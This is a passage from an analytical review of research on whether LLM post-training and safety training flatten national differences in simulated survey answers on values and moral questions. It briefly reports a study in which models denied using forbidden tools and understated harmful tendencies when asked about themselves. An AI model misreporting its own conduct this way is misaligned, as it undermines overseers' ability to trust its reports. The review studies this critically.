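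The human score of 37.9 measures differences within countries as well as between them. If half the people in every country said yes to a question and half said no, the score would be 50 even though the countries were identical. But a score near zero leaves little room for either kind of difference, so survey tuning flattened the answers both between and within countries. Ziaei's survey-tuned models also lost spread within countries.

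#### The pull toward the majority

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to majority anchoring, in which a tuned model settles on the most common human answer. The share of model answers matching that answer rose from 39–42% before tuning to 46–58% after. Models used an average of 2.1–2.7 different options per question before tuning and 1.1–1.7 after, compared with 3.6 for people.

Flattening can happen even if nobody prefers the majority view. Zhang and colleagues always took each model's most probable answer, which favours the most common one, so some of the lost diversity may still exist in the models' probabilities.

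Majority anchoring describes only some of the results, though. After tuning, Gemma 2 gave almost everyone the same answer to each question, but this matched the most common human answer only 48% of the time. On trust in people of another nationality, 54% of the people in the comparison chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a compromise close to most people's answers, but by my calculation "trust somewhat" would have been closer on average. The tuning data may explain the mismatch. The researchers deliberately selected varied answers for it, so its most common answer may differ from the population's.

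The example also counts against social desirability as the cause. Pressure toward approved answers should have made the models more trusting of foreigners, but they became less trusting.

#### The low-rank account

Zhang and colleagues also propose a cause inside the network. Training tends to favour simple, low-rank solutions, in which the network's internal activity varies in only a few independent directions. They suggest that survey tuning has to fit what it teaches about culture into a few directions left over from earlier training, so the strongest signal crowds out the weaker ones.

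To test this, Zhang and colleagues recorded the 100 most active units in each layer of the network for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the most active units before tuning were still among the most active afterwards. The tuned models also relied on a smaller set of units overall. This fits the account, but a model that gives everyone the same answer might use fewer units regardless of what made its answers uniform. Zhang and colleagues present the analysis as an interpretation, not as proof of a cause.

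The main result weakens the link between safety training and flattening, because training without any safety content had the same effect. It doesn't rule out desirability pressure as another cause, since all six models had already gone through their developers' post-training and had lower diversity scores than humans before survey tuning began.

### Base models that barely distinguish countries

Safety training can't erase national differences that a base model never expressed. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how someone from a given country would answer WVS questions. They compared the probability each model assigned to an answer with the share of people in that country who chose it. Only one of the seven, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, was a true base model. They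 also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's tuned version of it.

The base model's probabilities were nearly the same for every country. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the average match with the survey fell from 0.765 to 0.764, where 1 is a perfect match. Llama 3 Instruct's answers varied more between countries, the opposite of what we would expect if safety training erased cultural differences.

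The Instruct model's answers varied more but were still inaccurate. Its average match was 0.613, compared with 0.599 with a random country, so the differences it expressed were only slightly better than arbitrary ones. Tuned models also tend to put most of their probability on one option, so a small change in which option they favour can look like a large difference between two countries.

Ziaei's base model, from the closely related Llama 3.1 family, gave answers that varied too much within countries. The two findings are compatible, since a base model's answers can vary a lot for reasons that have little to do with the country in the prompt.

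Cao and colleagues then tuned the models to reproduce the whole distribution of answers in 46 countries, so that a model gained nothing by favouring the majority. They tested the models on eight African countries, having included no African country in the tuning data. On questions used in training, the match for the model that started as a base model was 0.858 with the correct country and 0.823 with a random one. The model must therefore have learned from its original training text much of what sets these countries apart, though it hardly used this information when asked before the survey tuning.

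This tuning slightly increased the base model's differences between countries and reduced the Instruct model's. After tuning, both models differed less between countries than people do. Cao and colleagues used a method that restricts the changes to a low rank, so the base model's increase shows that a low-rank change does not always make a model less sensitive to countries.

For the questions they tested, these results weaken the claims that safety training causes the flattening and that post-training removes differences between countries. But Cao and colleagues left the questions on religion and ethics out of the final test. Post-training could make a model more responsive to differences between countries on ordinary political questions and still push it toward one answer on homosexuality.

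### Moral questions in small and large models

Two related studies cover the moral questions that Cao and colleagues left out. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested five small models, including the base models GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. They compared the probabilities of sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". They averaged the results over several such word pairs to give each country a score on each of 19 moral topics, then compared these scores with WVS averages on a scale from −1 to 1.

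Across all topics, the variance between countries averaged 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models without safety training. On homosexuality, it was 0.209 in the survey but between 0.002 and 0.018 in these models. They therefore showed very little national difference on one of the topics where people most suspect that safety training erases such differences.

The size of this gap is uncertain because differences in log probability have no natural scale, so the variance depends on how the researchers convert them to scores. The correlation across topics between the models' variances and the survey's avoids this problem. It was slightly negative for all five models, so the models did not vary more on the topics where countries disagree most.

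The survey figures are also flawed, because Mohammadi and colleagues counted missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. A country whose survey omitted a question would therefore look stricter than one where everyone answered "never", which may exaggerate some of the human variance.

The question about wife-beating is also a weak test of whether differences between countries survive. In the survey data, its variance between countries was only 0.018, among the three lowest of the 19 topics. On the original ten-point scale, national averages have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on wife-beating and 2.1 on homosexuality. A model that answers "never" to the wife-beating question for everyone erases a lot of disagreement within some countries but relatively little difference between them.

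Larger tuned models seem to match the World Values Survey (WVS) better. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), the correlation with WVS averages was 0.50 for GPT-4o's scores, 0.44 for the tuned Gemma model's and −0.41 for the smallest Qwen model's. If safety training generally erased moral differences between countries, we might expect the tuned models to do worse.

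But these correlations are weak evidence about differences between countries, because they pool all countries and topics. A model that gave every country the same two scores, rating stealing as worse than divorce, could get a positive correlation without any information about national differences. The researchers also asked the GPT models directly for a rating but inferred the other models' ratings from probabilities. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached a correlation of only 0.04, so neither size nor tuning guarantees a high one.

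Even a high correlation between the model's scores and the survey's would not rule out desirability pressure, because the correlation would stay the same if safety training halved every gap between countries.

### Countries in the right order but too close together

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, distinguished between what a model infers from a country's name and what it infers about the person. Two small chat models, a Qwen and a Llama, answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey as if they were its respondents, 685 from each of 30 countries.

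When the prompt included only a person's gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between Qwen's national averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Prompts with the country's name and no description of the person also gave 0.52, while a full profile of 20 characteristics gave 0.44.

The models did far worse at the level of individuals. Within a country, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was never above 0.03, whereas a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. When Wang repeated one run, 95% of the variation within countries was random. Wang concludes that a country's name acts as a single assumption about its people, which details about the person hardly change.

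The models also placed countries too close together. The standard deviation of Qwen's national averages was 28% of the real figure with the full profile and 22% with the country's name alone. This seems better explained by the models having learned only roughly how countries differ than by safety training. A *w* of about 0.75 toward a single norm, in the formula for the pull toward approved answers, would shrink the differences by a similar amount, but most of the questions were about subjects such as trust in the police, interest in politics and satisfaction with life, where there is no obvious reason for safety training to favour one answer.

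Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, gave much more accurate estimates of national averages than Qwen did. The typical error was 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18.0% for Qwen.

#### Gay rights and a backward scale

Qwen ranked countries nearly in reverse order on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish (a correlation of −0.82) and whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt (−0.73). This was mainly because a low number means agreement on these questions, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers and did not say what they meant. When Wang labelled both ends of the scale in a further experiment, adding the country's name improved the ranking on 8 of 10 such questions instead of making it worse.

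A correlation of −0.82 is therefore evidence that Qwen distinguished the more tolerant countries from the less tolerant ones, although it reversed their order. If it had given the same approved answer for every country, its answers would not have ranked the countries at all.

Wang's results are evidence against the strong version of the claim, that a model gives one answer for every country. They are compatible with a weaker effect that shrinks differences between countries but keeps their order. Wang tested no base model, so the study can't show which stage of training caused the shrinkage.

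### The same lean in models from different developers

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten tuned models from American, European and Chinese developers with 63 survey questions, in the languages of 11 countries. All ten leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. If each developer's safety training shaped its models' values, models from different developers might have leaned toward different countries.

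Naming a country moved the answers closer to that country's values than switching to its language did, but neither removed the lean. On the WVS questions, the models' answers still varied between countries almost as much as people's did. The table shows the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the national averages divided by their mean.

| Question | People | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
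|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all WVS questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Importance of leisure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Abortion is justifiable | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Sex before marriage is justifiable | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Prostitution is justifiable | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Suicide is justifiable | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

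In the local-language study, each country had its own language, so changing the language could make the countries' answers differ more. Many countries shared one language in the study that found a loss of differences under Arabic prompts, so the two results may not conflict.

The pattern across topics is the evidence in these studies that best fits the claim about safety training. The models' answers varied nearly as much as people's overall, but much less than people's on homosexuality and abortion, where a developer is likely to worry about offensive answers. Suicide is a partial exception, although developers also train models to handle it carefully.

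Part of the shortfall comes from using the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean. If national averages on a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 2 in both the survey and the model, but a mean of 4 in the survey and 8 in the model, the coefficient is 0.50 for the survey and 0.25 for the model, even though the countries are equally far apart. The models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, so their lower coefficients partly reflect higher averages. The drop from 0.45 to 0.07 on abortion is too large for higher averages to explain fully.

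#### Skewed training text

The models' shared lean could come from their training text, which for the best-known models is mostly in English. If most of the training text about abortion comes from writers with similar views, a model may give those views by default. The text about other countries may also come mainly from outsiders. Developers use much of the same public text, so their models could end up with similar defaults without any safety training.

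But developers also have similar ideas about which answers are harmful, and some train their models on the replies of other companies' models. Agreement among ten tuned models could therefore come from the training text or from later tuning, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* leaves open which is responsible.

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues' study of small base models doesn't settle whether models learn a liberal outlook from English text. BLOOM rated homosexuality as far more acceptable than people did, which skewed text might explain. But on average, all five models also rated the 19 topics, which included stealing and taking bribes, as more acceptable than people did. This looks more like a general preference for positive wording than a liberal outlook.

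The shared lean makes safety training less likely to be the cause but does not rule it out. A model could learn a tolerant default from its training text, and safety training could then make that default harder to change on sensitive topics.

### Replies too alike for raters to choose between

Preference optimisation can also leave a model's answers uniform even when raters disagree, because raters can only choose among the replies they are shown, and those replies usually come from language models. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may want a reply that mentions faith. If all the replies are secular, that person's choice will reflect a preference about tone or length instead.

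In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday requests. The researchers had picked replies that expressed different values. People in every country disagreed widely about which they liked. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The models' replies covered the preferences of only 41% of people.

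Zhang and colleagues also checked how often a rater would see an alternative. When they drew four replies from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasised economic or physical security 30% of the time.

They then tested whether models could learn a preference from such replies, using PRISM, an existing preference dataset that draws on 21 models. A GPT-4o judge chose the reply closer to given values, such as traditional ones, and the researchers tuned two Llama models on these choices. The tuned models expressed those values more strongly than the originals only about half the time, which is roughly chance. The judge's choices were consistent, but the replies differed too little for the models to learn the preference.

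To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Traditional replies then appeared in 60% of the sets, and the tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

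These experiments suggest another way post-training could favour one set of values, even when no rater or rule rejects the alternatives. They also fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the chosen and rejected replies in standard preference data usually take nearly the same position. The models could write traditional replies when asked for variety, so they had not lost the ability to express traditional values.

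But the experiments don't show why the original replies were so alike. All 21 models were finished products, and their developers' safety training may have helped make their replies similar. If so, a developer who collects new preference data from such models will pass the effects of that training on to the next model, even if none of the new raters objects to a traditional answer.

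## What happens when models are asked indirectly

Models that usually give secular replies can write traditional ones when a prompt asks for variety. Indirect questions are another way to look for answers a model doesn't usually give. These questions work with people because they hide a person's answer from anyone who might disapprove. A language model has no reputation to protect, so if an indirect question changes its answer, the change must have another explanation.

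### List experiments on three models

Chupilkin ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The short list had four statements: two plus two equals five, the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals, and the Earth is flat. Each longer list added a fifth, that one of torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike or discrimination "can sometimes be justified". In a prompt describing an academic survey, Chupilkin asked the models only how many statements they agreed with. For each topic, every model received the short list 100 times and the longer one 100 times, with the statements in random order.

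Adding the statement about surveillance clearly raised the average count for all three models. The other three statements raised it for Claude and Gemini but made almost no difference for GPT-5. A placebo statement, "The Sun rises in the West", had no effect on any model. Chupilkin also asked the models yes-or-no questions on the same topics, again 100 times each.

| Model | Approved when asked yes or no | Count rose in the list experiment |
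|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None of the four | All four |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Surveillance | All four |
| GPT-5 | Surveillance | Surveillance |

When the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, only Gemini's and GPT-5's ratings of surveillance passed 50. Chupilkin concludes that Claude and Gemini have hidden approvals that direct questions don't reveal, but cautions that models don't have beliefs in the human sense.

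However, these lists did not conceal the model's answer about torture. In a human list experiment, people disagree about the harmless statements, so a count of 3 could arise in many ways. Here, two of the four harmless statements are plainly true and two are plainly false, so a model that knows this will answer 2 to the short list. When the statement about torture is added, an answer of 3 means the model agrees with it, and an answer of 2 means it doesn't. Claude's answers must therefore have changed for some reason other than privacy.

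Safety training may mostly target text that openly endorses something harmful. A bare "3" contains nothing for a rater to mark down, so training could have changed the "yes" and left the count alone, which would be a form of suppression. Alternatively, the neighbouring statements may change the task, in which case neither answer is more genuine than the other. Among facts about dolphins and the Earth, "torture can sometimes be justified" may come across as a claim to check for exceptions, whereas on its own it may seem to call for a moral stance.

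The statements are also weak, because a single conceivable exception makes each of them true. "Discrimination" could include a minimum age for buying alcohol, and someone who wants torture banned everywhere might still accept it in a far-fetched emergency. This is a reason not to call agreement "approval", but it doesn't explain the difference between the two methods, since the direct questions covered the same claims.

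Some of the counts may be wrong. The placebo shows that adding a fifth statement doesn't automatically raise the count, but it is as obviously false as a flat Earth, so it is easy to leave out. A model with no settled answer about a contested statement might include it in some runs and not in others. Two more placebos would help. One would be a contested but harmless statement, such as "A hot dog is a sandwich". The other would be a statement that nearly everyone rejects but that ends in the same words, such as "Cruelty for its own sake can sometimes be justified". If the second raised the count, the wording would be responsible.

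Sampling error is a smaller problem than in human surveys. If the model always answers 2 for the short list, the standard error from 100 runs of the longer list is at most 5 percentage points, about the same as in a human list experiment with 1,000 people per group. But the runs show only how often one model counts a statement in one prompt. Using four different harmless statements might change the result, and more runs of the same prompt wouldn't reveal that.

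#### Checking counts against behaviour

Researchers used a secret ballot in Mississippi to check indirect questions put to people. The nearest equivalent for models is their measured behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked the models to predict those rates. In one version, six small and mid-sized models said only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in. Across four sets of tests, the estimates from these counts did not correlate with what the models did (correlation 0.00, interval −0.09 to +0.10).

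Direct questions did hardly better, with a correlation of 0.04 across a larger set of models and tests. The models may have had no information about their own tendencies, in which case no method of questioning could have drawn it out. Predicting one's own behaviour is a different task from judging torture, so this result doesn't refute Chupilkin's, but it shows that an answer isn't more accurate just because it came from a list.

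### Third-person wording

Chapala and colleagues tested whether rewording could bring simulated survey answers closer to people's. They created 5,441 simulated Americans, the number of real respondents in their data from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each had a profile of eight characteristics, such as age, race and party. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and GPT-4.1-mini answered ten questions for them, in up to five versions:

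- the original wording
- a neutral, third-person wording, such as "How would this respondent assess ..."
- a reversed wording, for the six questions where this was feasible
- the original wording after an instruction to value logic and objectivity
- the original wording after a preamble that asked for sincerity and promised no judgement

To measure the direction of the errors, they defined a signed desirability gap:

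*D* = (model's desirability score − people's desirability score) / range of the scale

On an ordered scale, the desirability score is the average answer, with higher numbers for more desirable answers. If simulated people average 4 on a five-point scale and real people average 3, *D* is 1/4, or 0.25. For options without a usable order, the score is the share of people who choose the desirable option, and no division is needed. If 70% of simulated people and 50% of real people choose it, *D* is 0.20. A positive *D* means the model's answers are more socially desirable than people's.

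Nine of the ten questions had a desirable direction. With the original wording, the average gap was 0.22 for the small Llama model, 0.12 for the large one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The large Llama model's average is low partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its average absolute gap was 0.18. The table shows how each change of wording affected the absolute gaps, so a negative number is an improvement.

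| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and third-person wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third-person wording only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Reversed wording | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Preamble about sincerity | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero when calculated across the handful of questions rather than the thousands of simulated people. By that standard, most of the improvements don't generalise. The exception is the third-person wording on its own, which reduced the gap for two of the three models, but only by about a fifth.

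The preamble made GPT-4.1-mini's answers more desirable, although surveys use such statements for the opposite effect. The WVS questionnaire includes a similar statement. Chapala and colleagues suggest that a promise not to judge may draw attention to the possibility of judgement. This would fit the finding that models give more desirable answers when they can recognise a personality test.

Moving a model's answers away from the socially desirable option can make them less accurate. On same-sex marriage, the large Llama model already chose "favor" less often than real Americans did, with a gap of −0.17. The new wording moved its simulated people further toward "oppose", which doubled the error. Chapala and colleagues therefore count a change as reduced desirability bias only if the original gap was positive, the gap shrank, and the whole distribution of answers moved closer to people's.

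The desirable answers were also the more left-wing ones, but left and right differed little on drug addiction, so that question is a cleaner test. GPT-4.1-mini's gap on it fell from 0.30 to 0.24 with the new wording, and from 0.24 to 0.15 in data from 2024. The new wording therefore probably reduces a pull toward desirable answers and not just a lean to the left, but this is only one question.

#### Why the third person might help

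Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations, which their experiment can't distinguish. The third-person wording may contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. It may reduce flattery, because the model no longer states its own opinion to a user who might disagree. Or it may switch the model from playing a character to predicting what a person would say, which is what the researcher wanted.

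Blandfort and Pawar's results show that asking in the first person can alone change a model's answers. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". In tests of whether models use forbidden tools, models almost always denied it when asked about themselves. When asked the same questions about AI agents in general, they gave graded answers that correlated somewhat with what they actually did (0.26).

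Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the first-person wording had blocked general knowledge about AI systems, not the model's knowledge of itself. This is disappointing for anyone who wants a model to describe itself, but more encouraging for simulated surveys, which need general knowledge about groups of people. A first-person persona prompt may block some of that knowledge in the same way.

### Whether rewording restores national differences

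Chapala and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini ten WVS questions for simulated people in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. The neutral wording met their standard for reduced bias in all three countries on two of the questions, one about rule by a strong leader and the other about whether to put the environment before the economy. The table shows the desirability gap before and after rewording for four of the questions, assuming that no gap changed sign.

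| Question | Netherlands | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by a strong leader | 0.34 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.26 → 0.21 |
| Environment or economy first | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Asylum for refugees | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| Gay couples as parents | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

These figures can also be used to check the differences between countries, which Chapala and colleagues did not report. Equal gaps cancel out when two countries are compared, so the error in the comparison is the difference between their gaps. On asylum, the model overstated by 0.28 how much more welcoming the British are than the Germans, and rewording did not change this error.

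More generally, rewording made some national averages more accurate but not the differences between countries. Across the eight questions with a desirable direction, the largest error in comparing any two of the three countries averaged about 0.14 with the original wording and 0.15 with the new one. The three countries are culturally close, so a test with Egypt or Nigeria might turn out differently. In the study of the Middle East and North Africa, third-person questions similarly improved the averages, but the simulated answers clustered around them.

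### Word associations

Psychologists use association tests to study prejudice that people don't report. In the best known, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and researchers compare their speed for different pairings. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted this for eight tuned models. A prompt gives the model two names or groups and a list of words, and asks it to write one of the two next to each word. With the names Julia and Ben and a list of words about weddings and offices, the score is

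bias = share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1

If Julia gets all seven wedding words and Ben all seven office words, the score is 1. If each gets six of the expected words and one of the others, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.71. The score is 0 if the words are evenly mixed.

GPT-4 had shown little bias on standard tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to single anyone out, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But in one word test it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative ones to "black". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) also reports less bias on direct tests than on indirect ones in every model it covers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1.

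The result on sexual orientation is the most relevant to the claim about safety training. The models associated gay people with positive words and favoured gay candidates when asked to choose between two people. These indirect results lean the same way as the approved answer, so they don't suggest hidden disapproval.

It is also doubtful that the other associations are hidden opinions. The direct question asks whether a stereotype is true, while the word test makes the model give every word one of two labels. A model could reject the stereotype and still use it as the most obvious way to complete the list. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that much simpler programs, which learn only which words tend to occur together, produce associations similar to people's. An association test can therefore pick up patterns in the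 training text that are a poor guide to what a model would recommend. Bai and colleagues do report that their word test predicts biased choices between two people, although those choices were less biased.

#### What training does to the indirect answer

If post-training only covered up what a base model had learned, the model should give similar answers to an indirect test before and after post-training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with Meta's tuned version. The direct prompts asked how strongly the model agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons. The indirect prompts asked it to match the words itself, and a score of 50% would mean no bias in either direction.

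| Test | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: matched "black" with the negative side | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Indirect bias rose as direct bias fell, so post-training did more than hide an existing association. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the double meaning of "black" and "white". Their analysis of a smaller Llama 3 model's internal activity suggests that the tuned version represented the two words in the word lists mainly as colours, so it was less likely to treat the task as one about race. When the researchers instead used names associated with black and white Americans, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's rate fell to 38.5%, below an even split.

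They tested this explanation by replacing the smaller tuned model's internal activity for "black" and "white" with activity recorded from a prompt in which the words clearly meant race. This lowered the indirect bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the bias unexplained.

A model may answer an indirect question differently because it doesn't recognise that the subject is the same. If a tuned model seemed more accepting of wife-beating in an indirect test, researchers would need to check that it had recognised the subject before concluding that tuning suppresses this answer when the question is direct.

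### Values in everyday choices

Another indirect method is to give a model a practical problem and infer its values from what it chooses. According to the review by Ye and colleagues, models avoid claiming less admired values, such as the pursuit of pleasure, when they describe themselves, but express them when a prompt supplies a concrete situation. The review also covers political surveys in which some models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". After researchers corrected for this bias, the answers looked random. So a model's direct and indirect answers may differ because the direct answer revealed little about its values.

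Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave five American and five Chinese models a standard values questionnaire and multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each option in the multiple-choice questions expressed a different value, such as security, tradition or achievement. The correlation between the values in a model's questionnaire answers and those in its choices averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 American participants.

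The models differed even less in their practical choices than in their questionnaire answers, although the choices should have revealed any differences the questionnaires missed. The correlation between the values in their choices was at least 0.99 for every pair of models, compared with above 0.85 for most pairs on the questionnaire. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

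This contrast exaggerates how uniform the models are. Each person answered about 107 questions and most models answered 75,000, so chance affected the people's results far more. The people's average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models', which suggests that some options were better advice than others. Since the models played no national personas and all the participants were American, the study can't show whether models would choose differently for different countries.

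*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used prompts that placed models in 12 countries and 11 areas of life, such as health or religion, and covered 56 values. A model first stated whether it agreed with a value and later chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For example, GPT-4o-mini rejected "social power" in the context of health in Nigeria, but then chose to make medical decisions for its family.

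Shen and colleagues report that models' statements and choices often failed to match, and that for several models the match was worse for African and Asian countries. On their measure of this match, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. But the score leaves out cases where a model both agreed with a value and acted on it, so it can be low even when mismatches are rare. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 overall, although its statement and choice conflicted in only 15% of cases. Differences between countries may partly reflect how often the model rejected a value. The study also has no survey answers for comparison, so even a real mismatch wouldn't show whether the statement or the choice was closer to what Filipinos think.

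### A test that could separate suppression from missing knowledge

Sun and colleagues varied the type of question and the stage of training, but not the country. Shen and colleagues varied the type of question and the country, but tested only tuned models. A test of cultural flattening needs to vary all three at once, and none of these studies did.

Such a test could use the statement "Homosexuality can sometimes be justified", because countries differ far more on it than on wife-beating. A base model and its tuned version would each answer as people from a tolerant and an intolerant country, once directly and once through a list experiment. The simulated people would have to disagree on the harmless statements, such as "I prefer mornings to evenings", so that the number of statements a person agrees with doesn't reveal their answer about homosexuality. Both models should receive the prompt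 in the same format, for instance as a survey transcript to complete.

Suppose that surveys show a difference of 60 percentage points between the two countries. The table gives invented results that would fit three explanations.

| Explanation | Base, direct | Base, list | Tuned, direct | Tuned, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training suppressed the difference | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Post-training removed the difference | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
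| The base model lacked the information | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A single number can summarise the evidence for suppression:

hidden difference = (tuned list − tuned direct) − (base list − base direct)

It is 40 points in the first row and zero in the other two. Subtracting the base model's result removes any effect that lists have on both models equally. The differences would also have to be in the right direction and match the survey's ranking across many countries, because a list could produce large differences unrelated to real opinion.

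Counting errors could still mislead, because random answers shrink the differences between countries and base models probably count less reliably. If 40% of the base model's counts were random, its list result in the second row would fall from 50 to 30, and the formula would wrongly report a hidden difference of 20 points. Researchers could check for such errors by adding a harmless statement on which countries are known to differ, such as one about eating dinner after nine. Direct and list questions should show the same difference for that statement, so any shortfall in the list result would measure the effect of counting errors.

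If the counts had a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 runs of each list and each direct question per country would keep noise manageable, with a standard error of about 3 points for the hidden difference. Testing dozens of sensitive statements would be more useful than adding runs, since a result from one statement might not apply to others. Refusals would need to be counted separately in every condition.

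A low number in the table wouldn't prove that a model lacks the information. Post-training may affect counts as well as direct answers, and a base model may have information that neither kind of question reveals, like the knowledge of African countries that emerged only after Cao and colleagues' survey tuning. Tuning the base and post-trained versions on survey answers from some countries and testing them on others would help show whether they already had the information.

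Finally, a hidden difference would show that post-training suppressed something, but not that safety training did. Adding the Tulu 3 version trained without safety examples would test whether safety training was responsible. If the hidden difference appeared only in the standard version, the safety examples would be the cause.

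## Whether models should reproduce national differences on sensitive topics

Safety training could hide national differences without doing any harm. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that only 23% of people in Tajikistan said wife-beating is "never justified", compared with 91% in New Zealand. Many readers would want a chatbot to answer "never justified" in Tajikistan too. Whether it should do so depends on what the user has asked for.

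### Western values and human rights violations

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure what a developer would give up by making a model less Western. They put World Values Survey (WVS) questions to five models, in a prompt that named no country and ended with "my answer would be". For each model, they ranked countries by how closely its answers matched those of people there. They compared that ranking with five others, which ordered countries by how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) they are. A correlation of 1 would mean the model matched the most WEIRD countries best, and 0 would mean no relationship.

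To count human rights violations, they gave each answer to three models along with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An answer counted as a violation if at least two models labeled it as conflicting with an article. They repeated this with regional charters from South-East Asia, the Arab states and Africa.

| Model | Average of the five WEIRD correlations | Violations, Universal Declaration | South-East Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
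|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. They conclude that the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs rises as models represent more cultures.

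That gap comes from comparing the two models with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was just as WEIRD as GPT-4, but the two models differ from GPT-3.5 by only 0.1 to 1.7 points. BLOOM had slightly fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. The survey has a few hundred questions, so even the largest difference, between GPT-4 and BLOOM, is about a dozen answers.

The judging adds more uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues checked 150 verdicts by hand and found 91% of them correct. But if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never reported a violation would be correct 86% of the time. The three judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so each also evaluated its own answers.

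I also doubt that a low WEIRD score shows that a model represents other cultures. A model that answered at random would match WEIRD countries poorly, and it would often agree with statements such as "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". It would look less Western and worse on human rights without reflecting anyone's culture. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, still agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility.

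One of the published examples of a violation comes from a WVS question that asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government, even though the answer describes the practice without endorsing it.

### Support for limiting rights in eight languages

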